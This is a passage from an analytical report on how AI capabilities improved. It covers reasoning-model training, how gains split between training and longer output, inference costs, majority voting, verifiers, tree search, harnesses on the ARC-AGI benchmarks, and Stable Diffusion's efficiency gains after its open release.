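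The same experiment shows how much the scoring method can matter. With one human example, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0% when a program looked for an answer written in the benchmark's format, because 96.5% of its responses didn't follow that format. When the researchers asked the model to restate the final answer from the same solutions, it scored 86.9%.

All three models date from 2024, and none is a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1 and its successors. The results still matter for measuring progress, because developers often report scores with human examples. If those examples hold a model back, any new technique compared with that score will look better than it is.

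### How the behaviour moved into the parameters

Mathstral writes out its steps because its training data contained many worked solutions. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, which went further by using reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward.

In a basic version of this training, developers collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known results or programming tasks with tests. The model writes many chains of thought for each problem, and the program checks each chain's final answer. Training then adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in successful chains become more likely and those in failed chains less likely. After many rounds, the model writes long chains when given a hard problem.

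Rewarding right answers can teach a model useful reasoning steps without anyone marking each step. If a model gets the right answer more often when it rechecks its arithmetic, the reward also makes rechecking more common. This training needs a reliable way to check answers, which is much easier to find for algebra than for fiction.

For the original GPT-3 on arithmetic, the gain from the prompt and the gain from the written steps were the same, because without the prompt the model usually answered immediately. They now need separate definitions:

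- The prompt's gain is the score with the prompt minus the score with the question alone.
- The steps' gain is the score with written steps minus the score with an immediate answer.

A reasoning model writes out steps without being told to, so a prompt asking for them can add nothing even when the steps themselves greatly improve its answers. The Wharton result for o3-mini therefore doesn't show that chain of thought has stopped working. Sprague's comparisons with direct answers are evidence of how much the steps help, but mostly in models that weren't trained to reason this way.

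Reasoning models also seem to improve on a wider range of tasks than prompts did. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI in August 2025, compared pairs of models with and without reasoning training. Only about 10% of the benchmarks, including ones for writing fiction and guessing where a photograph was taken, showed essentially no improvement. Most of the others improved by more than 5 points. Ho and Berg caution that benchmarks favour tasks with answers that are easy to check, which are the tasks this training suits best.

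### How much comes from training and how much from longer output

Ho and Berg measured the improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models to their estimated training compute, then used it to compare o1 with GPT-4o, which they assumed was o1's starting point. The gain was a factor of about 9 on GPQA Diamond. Their figures across three benchmarks, including a similar comparison of Anthropic's Claude models, fell between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of around 10. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to training compute.

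Users can turn "extended thinking" on or off in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so Ho and Berg split the gain by comparing both settings with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They credited the gain with thinking off to training and the additional gain with thinking on to longer output, and found the two roughly equal. These gains multiply, so an even split of a tenfold gain means a factor of about 3.2 from each.

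Even with thinking off, a model may write at length before it answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens in this mode as its predecessor, so some of the gain credited to training came from longer output. Ho and Berg pointed this out, and Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, corrected for it two months later.

Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* plots the same Claude models' scores against the number of tokens they wrote. With tokens on a logarithmic scale, the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet lie close to a straight line, so each doubling of output raises the score by about the same amount. Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls slightly below the line. Ord attributes that difference in score at equal output length to training, and the rest of the improvement to longer output.

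| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer output | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longest chains were about 30 times as long as the older model's answers. The straight line can't continue forever, because scores can't exceed 100%. When Ord used a curve for Mock AIME instead, the split was less extreme, but longer output still accounted for most of the gain.

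The split is useful for estimating the compute needed per answer, since only the longer output increases it. It is less useful for identifying what caused the gains, because the two parts depend on each other. As Ord says, training teaches the model to make good use of a chain 30 times as long. Without the training, much of the 45 points on Mock AIME might disappear too.

Nobody can establish the split properly from public models either, because too much changes between releases. Ho and Berg assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training, as does Ord. But Anthropic called it an "upgraded version", which could cover other changes to the model or its data. OpenAI's o3 may have started from GPT-4.1, not GPT-4o. DeepSeek's models don't allow a clean comparison, because the company partly trained V3, the supposed starting point of its reasoning model R1, on output from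 an earlier version of R1.

Ord argues that any other improvements in Claude 3.7 Sonnet would only strengthen his conclusion, because they would inflate the gain at equal answer length. That follows if those improvements help about equally at every length, but if they help most with long answers, they instead inflate the share of the gain attributed to longer answers.

Ho and Berg's total has a similar problem. Newer GPT models benefited from better training methods as well as more compute, so the fitted curve overstates the effect of compute and therefore understates the gain from reasoning. The gain also depends on test settings, and tends to be larger when models are allowed more tokens.

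*The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 300 papers, finds the same difficulty across the field. It is often hard to tell whether a gain reflects better reasoning or comes from the prompt, the checking procedure or the benchmark. A clean experiment would be to train copies of one base model with and without reinforcement learning, then test both at the same output lengths. Ord notes that people inside the leading companies could do this easily.

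So the estimate of about 10 is plausible as an order of magnitude on mathematics and science tests. The direction of Ord's correction is persuasive, since he uses the same data and removes a known error, but I put little weight on the exact percentages.

### Whether the extra run-time cost lasts

If most of the gain comes from longer output, progress could become expensive. Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that more training would do little to prevent this. He estimates that matching the benefit of 100 times more run-time compute takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Companies could afford such increases at first because they started with very little reinforcement learning, but he expects further increases to become impractical soon.

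The estimate comes largely from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One shows scores on a mathematics competition rising from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more run-time compute. The other shows them rising only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more reinforcement learning compute. On a logarithmic scale, the second slope is about half the first, so reinforcement learning would need about 10,000 times more compute to match the improvement from 100 times more run-time compute.

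Epoch AI's February 2026 commentary *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* accepts much of this but calls the evidence thin. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, and each chart has few points. Better training methods can also change the slope. In one comparison at a much smaller scale, a newer method improved more than twice as fast as an older one.

The commentary mainly replies with an estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, for example, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score around 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for about the same score. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total price fell by a factor of only about 3 in eight months, equivalent to about 5 a year.

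At these rates, a result made 30 times as expensive by longer output would return to its original price in one and a half to just over two years. Price also reflects cheaper hardware and what companies choose to charge, so it isn't the same as compute. Epoch AI adds that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of the small models behind much of the fall in price, since models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be more brittle outside tests. The newest capabilities are also still expensive when they are released.

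A rising bill can also mean that people are giving models bigger tasks, as Ryan Greenblatt points out in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. Hiring a person for a task that takes twice as long also costs about twice as much, so he suggests measuring a model's cost as a fraction of what a human would charge for the same task. If that fraction stays constant as tasks get longer, the model isn't becoming less competitive, even though it uses more tokens.

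Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, but he illustrates the argument with invented data. Checking it would require comparing how fast run-time costs and task lengths have grown. His point also doesn't invalidate Ord's calculation, because Ord compares models on the same questions, so the tasks did not get larger.

### New ability or easier access to old ability

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new ways of solving problems or makes it do reliably what it could already do occasionally.

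Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted the problems solved at least once. This test is generous because a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

The models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but with many attempts the original models caught up and often did better. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Yue's team concluded that training had made good chains more frequent but had narrowed the range of chains the model produced. Lucky guesses could also explain this pattern, so the researchers read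 the chains for some of the hardest problems and found valid reasoning in most cases.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL*. They suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few subjects, so they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original failed in every attempt. The gains were greatest where the original was weak. On some mathematics tests where the original was already strong, the trained model did no better than it when both were given many attempts, much as Yue's team had found.

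The two results are compatible if the effect depends on the starting model and on the length and breadth of training. Nvidia's model had learned from another model's reasoning before the experiment began, so the experiment doesn't show what reinforcement learning would add to a model fresh from pretraining. A model can also fail every attempt at a problem it is able to solve. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of success per attempt, it would fail all of 256 attempts about 97% of the time.

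On long tasks the distinction matters less in practice, because errors compound. Over 50 steps, raising the success rate per step from 80% to 99% raises the chance of finishing from about 1 in 70,000 to about 60%. Training that only made existing skills more reliable would therefore look like a new ability to users. Epoch AI says that reinforcement learning has made some tasks possible that no amount of run-time compute could achieve before, including many of the long software tasks that the research organisation METR uses to test models.

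## Voting, search and harnesses around an unchanged model

Yue's team counted a problem as solved if any of a model's many attempts was right. But a user with 256 answers and no answer key has to pick one, so the value of the extra attempts depends on how well they pick.

A harness, or scaffolding, is a program that calls a model repeatedly, passes results from one call to the next and chooses an answer, all without changing the model's parameters. Simple harnesses count votes, and more elaborate ones explore partial solutions, run code or keep notes. Most of them use more run-time compute to get better answers.

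### Majority voting

In majority voting, a program sends the same question to the model many times. The model picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so the chains of thought differ. The program submits the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning that led to it. Xuezhi Wang and co-authors introduced the method soon after chain-of-thought prompting and named it self-consistency.

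Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gets it right 60% of the time. With three independent attempts, the vote is right if all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), which comes to 64.8%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same sum gives 35.2%, so voting has made the answer worse. More votes push the two cases further apart:

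| Chance that one attempt is right | 3 votes | 5 votes | 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | about 98% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | about 2% |

When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one wins the vote if it is more common than any single wrong answer, even if it gets less than half the votes. If a model is right 30% of the time, the right answer wins a large vote when the mistakes are spread evenly over ten different answers, but loses when 40% of the attempts make the same mistake.

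A benchmark contains both kinds of question. If 70% of its questions are like the first row and 30% like the second, a single attempt scores 54% on average, five votes score about 57%, and the score approaches 70% as votes are added. It can't go higher because voting then gives the wrong answer to almost all of the other 30%. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) uses a model of this kind to explain why scores rise smoothly with the number of votes and then flatten.

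The compute-equivalent gain from voting is hard to estimate. Davidson and colleagues studied Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google had fine-tuned on scientific text. On their fitted curves, adding a majority vote raised the total gain from 5 to 6 on GSM8K and from 5 to 12 on the science questions in MMLU. On MATH it rose from 1,700 to 1.2 million, but that increase reflects the fitted curve more than the effect of voting. Voting multiplied run-time compute by at least 16 on the easier benchmarks and at least 64 on the harder ones.

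### Trained verifiers

Voting fails when the right answer is rare among the samples. A verifier, a model trained to judge solutions, can in principle find one right answer among a hundred.

Cobbe's team built their verifier for GSM8K. A language model wrote 100 solutions to each of 7,500 training problems, and a program marked each solution by checking its final answer against the known one. The team then fine-tuned a copy of the model to predict those marks. At about 200 tokens each, the 750,000 solutions totaled 150 million tokens, or 0.05% of the 300 billion that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. For a new problem, the original model writes 100 candidate solutions, the verifier rates them, and the system submits the one with the highest rating.

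With the verifier, a GPT-3 model of about 6 billion parameters outscored the 175-billion-parameter version, which the team had fine-tuned on the same problems but used without a verifier. Davidson and colleagues put the gain at above 26 and the run-time compute at 200 times that of a single answer, because the system writes 100 solutions and then reads all 100.

Marking only the final answer counts a solution as good even if it reached the right number by luck. In 2023 Lightman and co-authors at OpenAI had people mark every step instead. This raised the score by about 8 percentage points with no extra compute at run time, which Davidson and colleagues convert to a further gain equivalent to about 8 times more training compute. The conversion assumes that the score rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute between two models. Using 200 times more training compute had added 20 points,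 so 8 points correspond to a factor of 200 to the power 8/20.

Programming allows a better check, because a computer can run the candidates. AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, writes thousands of programs for each problem, drops those that fail the example tests in the problem statement, and submits ten of the rest. A version with 300 million parameters and a million samples per problem beat one with 9 billion parameters and a thousand samples. The larger version had taken about 100 times as much compute to train, but the smaller one used about 33 times as much per problem, because it generated a thousand times as many samples at about one-thirtieth of the compute each.

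### Tree search

Unlike voting and verification, which apply only to finished solutions, tree search checks a solution while the model is still writing it, so a bad first step doesn't use up a whole attempt.

Yao and co-authors introduced Tree of Thoughts in 2023 and tested it on the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, the harness prompts the model for possible first steps, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. It then prompts the model to rate how likely the remaining numbers are to reach 24. It drops the poor positions and prompts for next steps from the promising ones, here 10 − 4 = 6 and then 4 × 6 = 24. If a branch does not reach 24, the search can go back to an earlier position.

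The search visited about 70 positions per puzzle. At each one, it called the model once to propose steps and three times to rate them, for about 280 calls in total. The calls are shorter than a full solution, but Davidson and colleagues still expect the method to use more than 100 times the compute of a single chain.

Language Agent Tree Search, or LATS (Zhou et al., 2023), adds information from outside the model. The model takes actions, such as testing the code it has written, and LATS estimates the value of each branch from the results, the model's own rating and its written reflections on earlier failures. The search spends more effort on branches with high estimates. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, LATS tries five continuations at each of up to eight levels. Each continuation takes one call to write and one to reflect on, so a problem takes up to 80 calls.

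GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with an ordinary few-shot prompt on HumanEval. If GPT-4 took ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5, LATS improved performance by more than a tenfold increase in training compute would have. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of either model, so Davidson and colleagues relied on common estimates.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Run-time compute, as multiple |
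|---|---|---|
| Verifier choosing among 100 candidates, GSM8K | over 26 | 200 |
| Tree of Thoughts, Game of 24 | not measurable from the data | over 100 |
| LATS, HumanEval | over 10 | about 80 |
| AlphaCode, a million samples instead of a thousand | over 100 | 1,000 |

Using a verifier multiplies the small model's compute per answer by 200, but the model is only 26 times smaller than the one it replaces, so each answer takes nearly eight times as much compute. Which model uses less compute overall depends on how many questions people ask. Training the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP more than training the small version. At 200 tokens per solution, the small model with its verifier uses about 4.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP more per question, so it uses less compute in total until it has answered about 650 million questions. A researcher demonstrating what a model can do will never ask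 that many, but a popular service might.

### The same budget for every method

Papers that introduce a harness often compare it with a single attempt by the same model. A method that makes 80 calls should beat one that makes a single call, however it uses the extra calls. It would be fairer to compare the harness with a plain vote that uses the same number of calls.

Wang and colleagues ran this comparison for seven methods on five datasets, mostly with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They allowed each method about 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. Voting used 20 independent chains. In multi-agent debate, six copies of the model answered, read one another's answers and revised their own over three rounds, using 18 calls in total. In Reflexion, the model made ten attempts and wrote a critique after each of the first nine.

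Voting did best on four of the datasets and about as well as the other methods on the fifth, HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. Reflexion did worst on all five. Prompts that told the model to plan first or to split the problem into parts also mostly lost their advantage. They did better when combined with voting, and on HotpotQA planning plus voting beat ordinary voting.

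Debate turned out to be weak because its answers are not independent. Wang's team found that the six answers became less varied with each round, as the copies converged on one answer, whether or not it was right. Later rounds also use more compute, since every copy has to read everything the others wrote.

Tree of Thoughts still beat other methods when its compute was counted, but only with a strong model. On the Game of 24 with GPT-4, the other methods levelled off early at low scores, and the tree search beat them by a wide margin. With GPT-3.5, it did considerably worse than voting. The method depends on the model's ratings of half-finished solutions. If those ratings are unreliable, the search uses extra compute and still discards good branches.

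The five main datasets cover mathematics and question answering, where the model can rely only on its own judgement. Their results may not apply to programming, where LATS can learn from running its code. But the gain of 10 for LATS in programming comes from a comparison with unequal budgets, in which GPT-4 got one attempt and GPT-3.5 got up to 80 calls. A fair comparison would test LATS against 80 independent programs from GPT-3.5, filtered by the same tests.

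Snell and co-authors (2024) asked whether compute is better used to run a model or to make it larger. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, summarises their result as showing that well-allocated run-time compute, for example for generating and choosing among several candidates, can be more effective than adding parameters. Choosing among candidates doesn't help if the smaller model never produces the right answer.

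### Harnesses for the ARC puzzles

The best public record of what harnesses add comes from ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks that François Chollet began in 2019. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles manageable, but language models did very badly on them for years. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmarks, tests systems on puzzles it keeps private and publishes the cost with each score.

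In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research described a harness for the first version of ARC-AGI in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*. He had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs per puzzle, each a guess at the rule. The harness ran every program on the example pairs and chose among them by how well they reproduced the known outputs. He also gave the model worked examples of careful reasoning and better text descriptions of the grids, and had it revise some of its programs. He reached 50% on the public test puzzles after about six days of work, according to Redwood Research. GPT-4o without a harness scored 5%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*.

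Sampling many programs can work even when correct ones are very rare, because each puzzle comes with examples to test them against. If one program in 1,000 is correct, there is an 87% chance that 2,048 attempts include at least one, and a 99.97% chance that 8,000 do. ARC Prize reports that Greenblatt scored 43% with 2,048 programs per puzzle, and says accuracy should keep rising with the logarithm of compute as long as an outside check can recognise the answer. However, a program can reproduce all the examples and still fail on the new grid.

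This kind of work had become so common by 2025 that ARC Prize called that year the "Year of the Refinement Loop". In such a loop, a program proposes a solution to a puzzle, gets feedback and tries to improve the solution, repeatedly. Some entrants ran the loop around commercial models. Poetiq, a start-up, used Google's Gemini 3 Pro and scored 54.0% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version of the benchmark.

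Land, an independent researcher, then reached 72.9% with a harness around GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. He submitted it in December 2025, and ARC Prize announced the result on 3 February 2026. These were the main entries on the leaderboard that day:

| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
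| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45.1% | $77.16 |
| Poetiq's harness around Gemini 3 Pro | 54.0% | $30.57 |
| Land's harness around three models | 72.9% | $38.99 |

(Land's abstract lists the 54.0% as the score of Gemini 3 Pro on its own, but his table credits it to Poetiq. The table has no entry for the plain model.)

Land's harness scored 20 points higher than GPT-5.2, the model that wrote most of its candidates, and cost about 20 times as much. Failed calls to OpenAI's service probably inflated the bill. On the public puzzles, where Land ran the system himself, it scored 76.1% at $19.69 per task. He had tuned it on those puzzles, but it scored only about 3 points lower on the private ones, so overfitting can't explain much of the gain.

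The harness produces up to 29 candidate answers by giving the model a text description of the grids, showing it a picture of them, or asking it for a program. It stops after eight if those largely agree. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then act as judges. Each reads all the candidates with their reasoning and gives two points to its first choice and one point to its second. The benchmark allows two guesses, so the harness submits the two grids with the most points.

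Land designed the judges to overrule a mistaken majority. On one puzzle, twelve candidates produced the same wrong grid, eight produced another wrong grid, and only one produced the right grid. Voting would have selected the two wrong grids for submission. The judges found that the candidates applied the same rule and differed only in how they treated the edge of the grid, and used one guess for each reading.

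Because Land published the data from his public run, we can see how much the judging added when both methods chose from the same candidates. The 120 public puzzles contain 167 grids to fill in:

- A majority vote would have got 120 right.
- The judges' selections got 127 right.
- The judges solved one more by combining parts of several wrong candidates.
- At least one candidate was right on 144.

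Judges that read the full reasoning got seven more grids right than voting did, and they accounted for about 13% of the system's total cost. They still chose the wrong answer on 17 grids where the right one was among the candidates. Often the new grid in these cases contained something that the examples didn't explain, and the judges chose the majority answer.

Land also reports that fixed reasoning templates and repeated refinement made his results worse, because the candidates became too similar. That agrees with what Wang's team found about debate, although Greenblatt's and Poetiq's harnesses did better when they revised earlier attempts. A full run cost about $2,400, so Land couldn't afford to test each component separately, and it is unclear how much the pictures or the mix of models contributed.

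### Memory and the two scores of GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The player must discover the controls and the goal by playing, and the score depends on how many actions the player takes. Under the rules in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a player who needs 100 actions to complete a level with a human baseline of 10 scores (10/100)², or 1%, on it.

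A game can take hundreds of actions, so it matters what the model remembers between them. ARC Prize tests all models with the same simple harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that this harness had lowered the company's scores. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also removed the oldest part.

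OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of deleting old messages, used "compaction", which summarises a conversation when it gets too long. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has an interest in better scores for its models, but ARC Prize later ran its own comparison with GPT-6 Astra and found an even larger difference.

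ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, gives results on private games for two harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the visible notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between actions and compacts long conversations, as OpenAI's own products do. The costs below are for the whole test, rounded to the nearest hundred dollars:

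| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. Changing the harness raises the score by 36 points at maximum effort and by 80 at low effort, and it makes the test cheaper at every setting. On the games that Astra solved under both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast.

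Land's harness raised accuracy by using more computation. The Provider Adapter saves computation that the Standard harness makes the model repeat, so the 36 points are better understood as what the model loses when it can't use a memory it was trained to use. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as the fairest way to compare companies, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. Both harnesses are reasonable tests, but people have mixed up their results. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had made the same comparison.

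Outsiders had already achieved a larger gain on the public games. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports 85.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, up from 13.3%, with a harness in which the model keeps notes and writes code that simulates each game. In one game, the agent checked its code against twenty observed frames while carrying out a 42-action plan. Some of the improvement in score probably comes from memory alone, since OpenAI's two settings accounted for 25 points. The underlying model also matters a great deal, since GPT-5.5 reached only 50.2% with the same type of harness.

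In August, NVIDIA reported that Claude Opus 5 achieved a perfect score on the public games in a harness called AVO, which combines a long-term memory with a supervisor that steps in when the agent gets stuck. ARC Prize had measured about 30% for the model alone. NVIDIA warns against attributing the difference to the harness, because the reasoning settings and test conditions differed. The public games are also easier than the private ones. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports that the benchmark's designers intended the public games as a demonstration and advise against reading self-reported scores as progress toward general intelligence.

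Adding machinery around a model doesn't always help. ARC Prize reports that one of the three winning entries in its 2026 competition, which awarded its first prizes in July, scored best with all its extra machinery turned off.

### Harnesses in software work

Some researchers think harnesses have added almost nothing to general software engineering. They argue that a developer can give a model a few general tools, train it by reinforcement learning to use them, and get most of what an elaborate harness would provide.

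METR (2026) has the most direct measurements. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In February 2026, it compared its default harnesses with the commercial coding products Claude Code and Codex. One of the defaults, ReAct, is about as simple as an agent can be, since the model just takes an action, receives the result and repeats. Another, Triframe, adds an adviser that suggests a strategy before each action. Claude Opus 4.5 did not appear to have a longer time horizon with Claude Code than with METR's defaults, nor did GPT-5 with Codex. METR had found much the same in earlier tests.

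The additional engineering in two well-funded products brought no measurable benefit over a basic loop that runs the model's commands and returns the results. The model still needs that loop to write software, because it couldn't attempt most of METR's tasks without it. The finding also doesn't cover people working alongside the products, who may value features that a test of autonomous work doesn't measure.

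Narrow software problems with a precise measure of success may be different. NVIDIA also ran AVO for seven days on a small program that performs attention, the step in which a Transformer relates each token to the others. The harness tried more than 500 ideas and kept 40 versions, testing each on the hardware. The best was up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, a widely used program for the same job. But NVIDIA doesn't report how well the same model would have done in a simple loop, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the harness.

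The software evidence and the ARC results can both be right. On a programming task, a basic loop already gives the model a record of its work and a way to check it, which are what it needs most. Greenblatt's harness gave GPT-4o a way to check its work, and the Provider Adapter restored Astra's memory. A more elaborate harness has less to add when the model already has both memory and a way to check its work.

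### How soon the next model caught up

No harness kept a clear lead on the ARC puzzles for long. Greenblatt published in June 2024, and that December OpenAI's reasoning model o3 set a new record on the same benchmark without an outside harness. On the February 2026 leaderboard, GPT-5.2 on its own scored 52.9%, close to Poetiq's 54.0%, at a sixteenth of the cost.

Claude Opus 5 beat Land's 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2 less than eight months after he submitted it. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported on 24 July 2026 that the model scored 90.4% without an outside harness. Other models may have passed Land's score earlier, since he wrote that releases after his submission had already narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra came within a fraction of a point of AVO's perfect score about a month later, on harder games and with only its provider's memory features. It did not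 come that close under the Standard harness.

A harness can be moved to the new model. Land expects his design to score higher with stronger models, but with a smaller lead over the best of them alone. On ARC-AGI-2, a model now scores 90.4% without a harness, so a harness can add at most 9.6 points.

The newer models work partly like the harnesses they overtook. A reasoning model can try an approach, check it and start again within one long chain, so some of the run-time compute has moved from the harness into the model's own output. The total can still fall. GPT-5.2 reasoned at length but cost $1.90 per puzzle, compared with $30.57 for Poetiq's loop.

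## Stable Diffusion after its open release

A harness works from outside a model, so people can build one even for a model that a company keeps on its own servers. Other improvements require access to the model's parameters. In August 2022, Stability AI published the parameters of Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written descriptions. A week later, Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that one crucial difference from OpenAI's DALL-E was that "they released the whole thing".

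Over the next fifteen months, researchers cut the computation needed to generate an image by more than a factor of ten. Others made the model fit on ordinary graphics cards and trained it to generate faces and styles it previously could not.

### How noise becomes an image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program takes an image x₀, mixes in random noise ε, and has a neural network predict the noise from the mixture:

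xₜ = αₜ x₀ + σₜ ε

As t increases, α shrinks and σ grows, until almost nothing of the image is left. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted noise and the real noise.

To make a new image, a program called a sampler starts from pure noise. It runs the network to estimate the noise, removes part of it, and repeats. One step isn't enough because many different images could have produced the same heavily noised one, and a network trained on squared error predicts their average, which is a blur. Each step rules out some of the possibilities, so the next prediction is sharper. The original method took 1,000 steps, according to *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to speed up these models.

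Running a network over every pixel hundreds of times takes a lot of compute, and much of it goes into detail that people barely notice. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) therefore first trained an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a small grid of numbers (the latent space) and expands it again. The diffusion model then works only on this grid, and the autoencoder's decoder turns the result into pixels once, at the end.

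Stable Diffusion's autoencoder shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 8 and keeps four numbers per position:

- Pixels: 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 values
- Latent space: 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 values, or 48 times fewer

Computing time usually falls by less than the number of values does. Rombach and colleagues compared models of equal size on inpainting, which means filling in a missing part of an image. Shrinking each side by a factor of 4 left one-sixteenth as many positions, but training was only about three times as fast. The images were also better after the same number of passes through the data. Shrinking each side by a factor of 32 lost too much information, and factors between 4 and 16 worked best.

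Compression also reduces image quality, because the decoder can't restore everything the encoder discarded. Rombach and colleagues warn that this can limit tasks that need pixel-level accuracy.

### Who made it and what it took

Patrick Esser of the company Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the project, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. Both co-wrote the latent diffusion paper. Stability AI supplied the computers, and the non-profit LAION supplied the images and captions. The denoising network, a U-Net, has 860 million parameters. It receives the prompt through a 123-million-parameter text encoder from OpenAI's openly released CLIP model.

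CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* gives the training time as 150,000 hours on A100s, NVIDIA's main data-centre processors at the time. The team used 256 of them, so training would have taken about 24 days without interruptions. If the processors ran at 30% of their top speed, a typical rate, training used about 5 × 10²² FLOP, or a sixth of GPT-3's training compute.

Latent Space's *How Open Source is eating AI*, a history of Stable Diffusion's first months, puts the cost of training the model at $600,000, or $4 per processor-hour. Stability AI's chief executive hinted that the company paid much less. He also said that experiments had used about 13 times as much compute as the final training.

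Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to researchers first and to the public on 22 August 2022. Its licence allows commercial use but forbids some harmful uses, so strict advocates of open source don't consider it open source. In this report's terms, it is an open-weight model.

### Counting passes through the network

The simplest measure of compute per image is how many times the U-Net runs. Most users also want the image to follow the prompt closely, and the usual way to achieve this doubles the count. In classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans at Google devised, the network runs twice at each step, once with the prompt c and once with an empty prompt ∅. The sampler combines the two predictions:

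guided prediction = s × ε(x, c) + (1 − s) × ε(x, ∅)

With the common setting s = 7.5, the result is 7.5 times the first prediction minus 6.5 times the second, which exaggerates the difference the prompt makes.

| Method | Steps | Passes per step | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common setting at release | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| DPM-Solver++ (2022) | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Latent consistency model (2023) | 4 | 1 | 4 |
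| Adversarial distillation (2023) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Fewer steps from the same model

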